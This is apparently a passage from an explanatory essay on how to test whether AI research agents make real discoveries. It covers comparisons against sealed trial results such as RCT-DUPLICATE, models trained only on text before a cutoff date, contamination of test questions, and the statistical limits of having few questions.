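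A mismatch may also mean that the two studies addressed different questions. For GRADE, the team points to differences in how doctors adjusted doses and how the records captured the outcome. Anyone testing an AI agent should check, before sealing, that the agent's data can answer the question the reference study will address.

The trials were also chosen because insurance records suited them. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a review of 106 such pairs, found only moderate agreement. But other researchers have adopted the rules. *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes* added a fourth rule about direction and applied all four to a new trial once its results appeared.

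The RCT-DUPLICATE researchers now use such comparisons to prepare for questions that no trial has answered. They imitate a finished trial, measure how far their estimate is from its result, and apply the same set-up to a related question, such as knee surgery instead of hip surgery. They then check whether the new conclusion would hold if the estimate were off by a similar amount. The same check could be applied to an AI agent. If it overestimated a known effect by 0.10, its next finding would need to hold after subtracting about 0.10. This assumes that the two errors are similar, which nobody can test until a trial answers the second question.

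### Models that stop at a chosen date

Researchers can train a model only on text written before a past discovery instead of waiting for new results. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model trained only on knowledge available in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

General relativity makes numerical predictions, so it suits a test on results the model cannot have seen. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, but the finished theory gives about 1.75. A model that repeated the best published answer of 1911 would get about half the right value, so agreeing with the literature would lower its score.

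Keeping later knowledge out of the test is difficult. Old books often have modern prefaces, and scans can carry the wrong date. Later knowledge may also enter when people or newer models train the model to answer questions. A tester's question about starlight near the Sun can hint at where to look. The exact cutoff date matters too, because Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a draft of general relativity in 1913.

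Existing date-limited models are much weaker than current agents. Ranke-4B, a small model built for historical research, has a version trained only on text up to 1913. That version learned from about 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while large modern models learn from trillions. If such a model failed to derive general relativity, nobody could tell whether the problem was too hard or the model too weak. Success would be remarkable, but it would cover only one question, chosen because its answer is famous.

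A model from 1911 would also never have seen computer code, so it could not show how well an agent analyses data. For that purpose it would be more useful to train the same model twice, with cutoffs a year apart, and test both versions on papers published between the two cutoffs. Any advantage of the later version would measure what it gained from having seen the papers or related work. Owen and Bye's study unintentionally made a similar comparison, but its newer models were probably more capable as well as trained on later data.

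### What these tests cost

Few good questions are available. Kirgis and colleagues had two, and RCT-DUPLICATE has six finished predictions. Suppose a sound agent matches 80% of sealed results and an unsound one matches 40%. Four matches out of six would be only 1.8 times as likely from the sound agent as from the unsound one, while sixteen out of twenty would be about 800 times as likely.

The answers can also take years. RCT-DUPLICATE announced its seven predictions in 2019, and in April 2026 one of the trials was still running. An AI agent's developer will usually have replaced the model before such a slow test ends. Questions about scheduled data, such as next year's wave of a health survey or the next election's county results, can be answered sooner and many at a time. But they mostly suit forecasts and updates of known analyses, and are less useful for testing discoveries.

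Sealed questions also expire, because later models may learn the reference paper once it is public, as happened with SDPO. One of the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues used has since been published. To track progress, a tester needs new questions for each generation of models and has to show that they are as difficult as the old ones. Running an older model on both sets helps with that, provided it hasn't seen either.

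An unpublished reference may also be wrong, and fewer people will have checked it than a published one. Trials can mislead by chance. RCT-DUPLICATE estimated 0.67 for EINSTEIN-PE, a trial of a blood-clot drug, whose actual result was 1.12. But the companion trial, EINSTEIN-DVT, had found 0.68. The tester should therefore decide in advance how to investigate a mismatch and, when the budget allows, ask a second team to produce the reference result independently. If the two teams' results differ from each other as much as the agent's result differs from either, the question cannot show that the agent was wrong.
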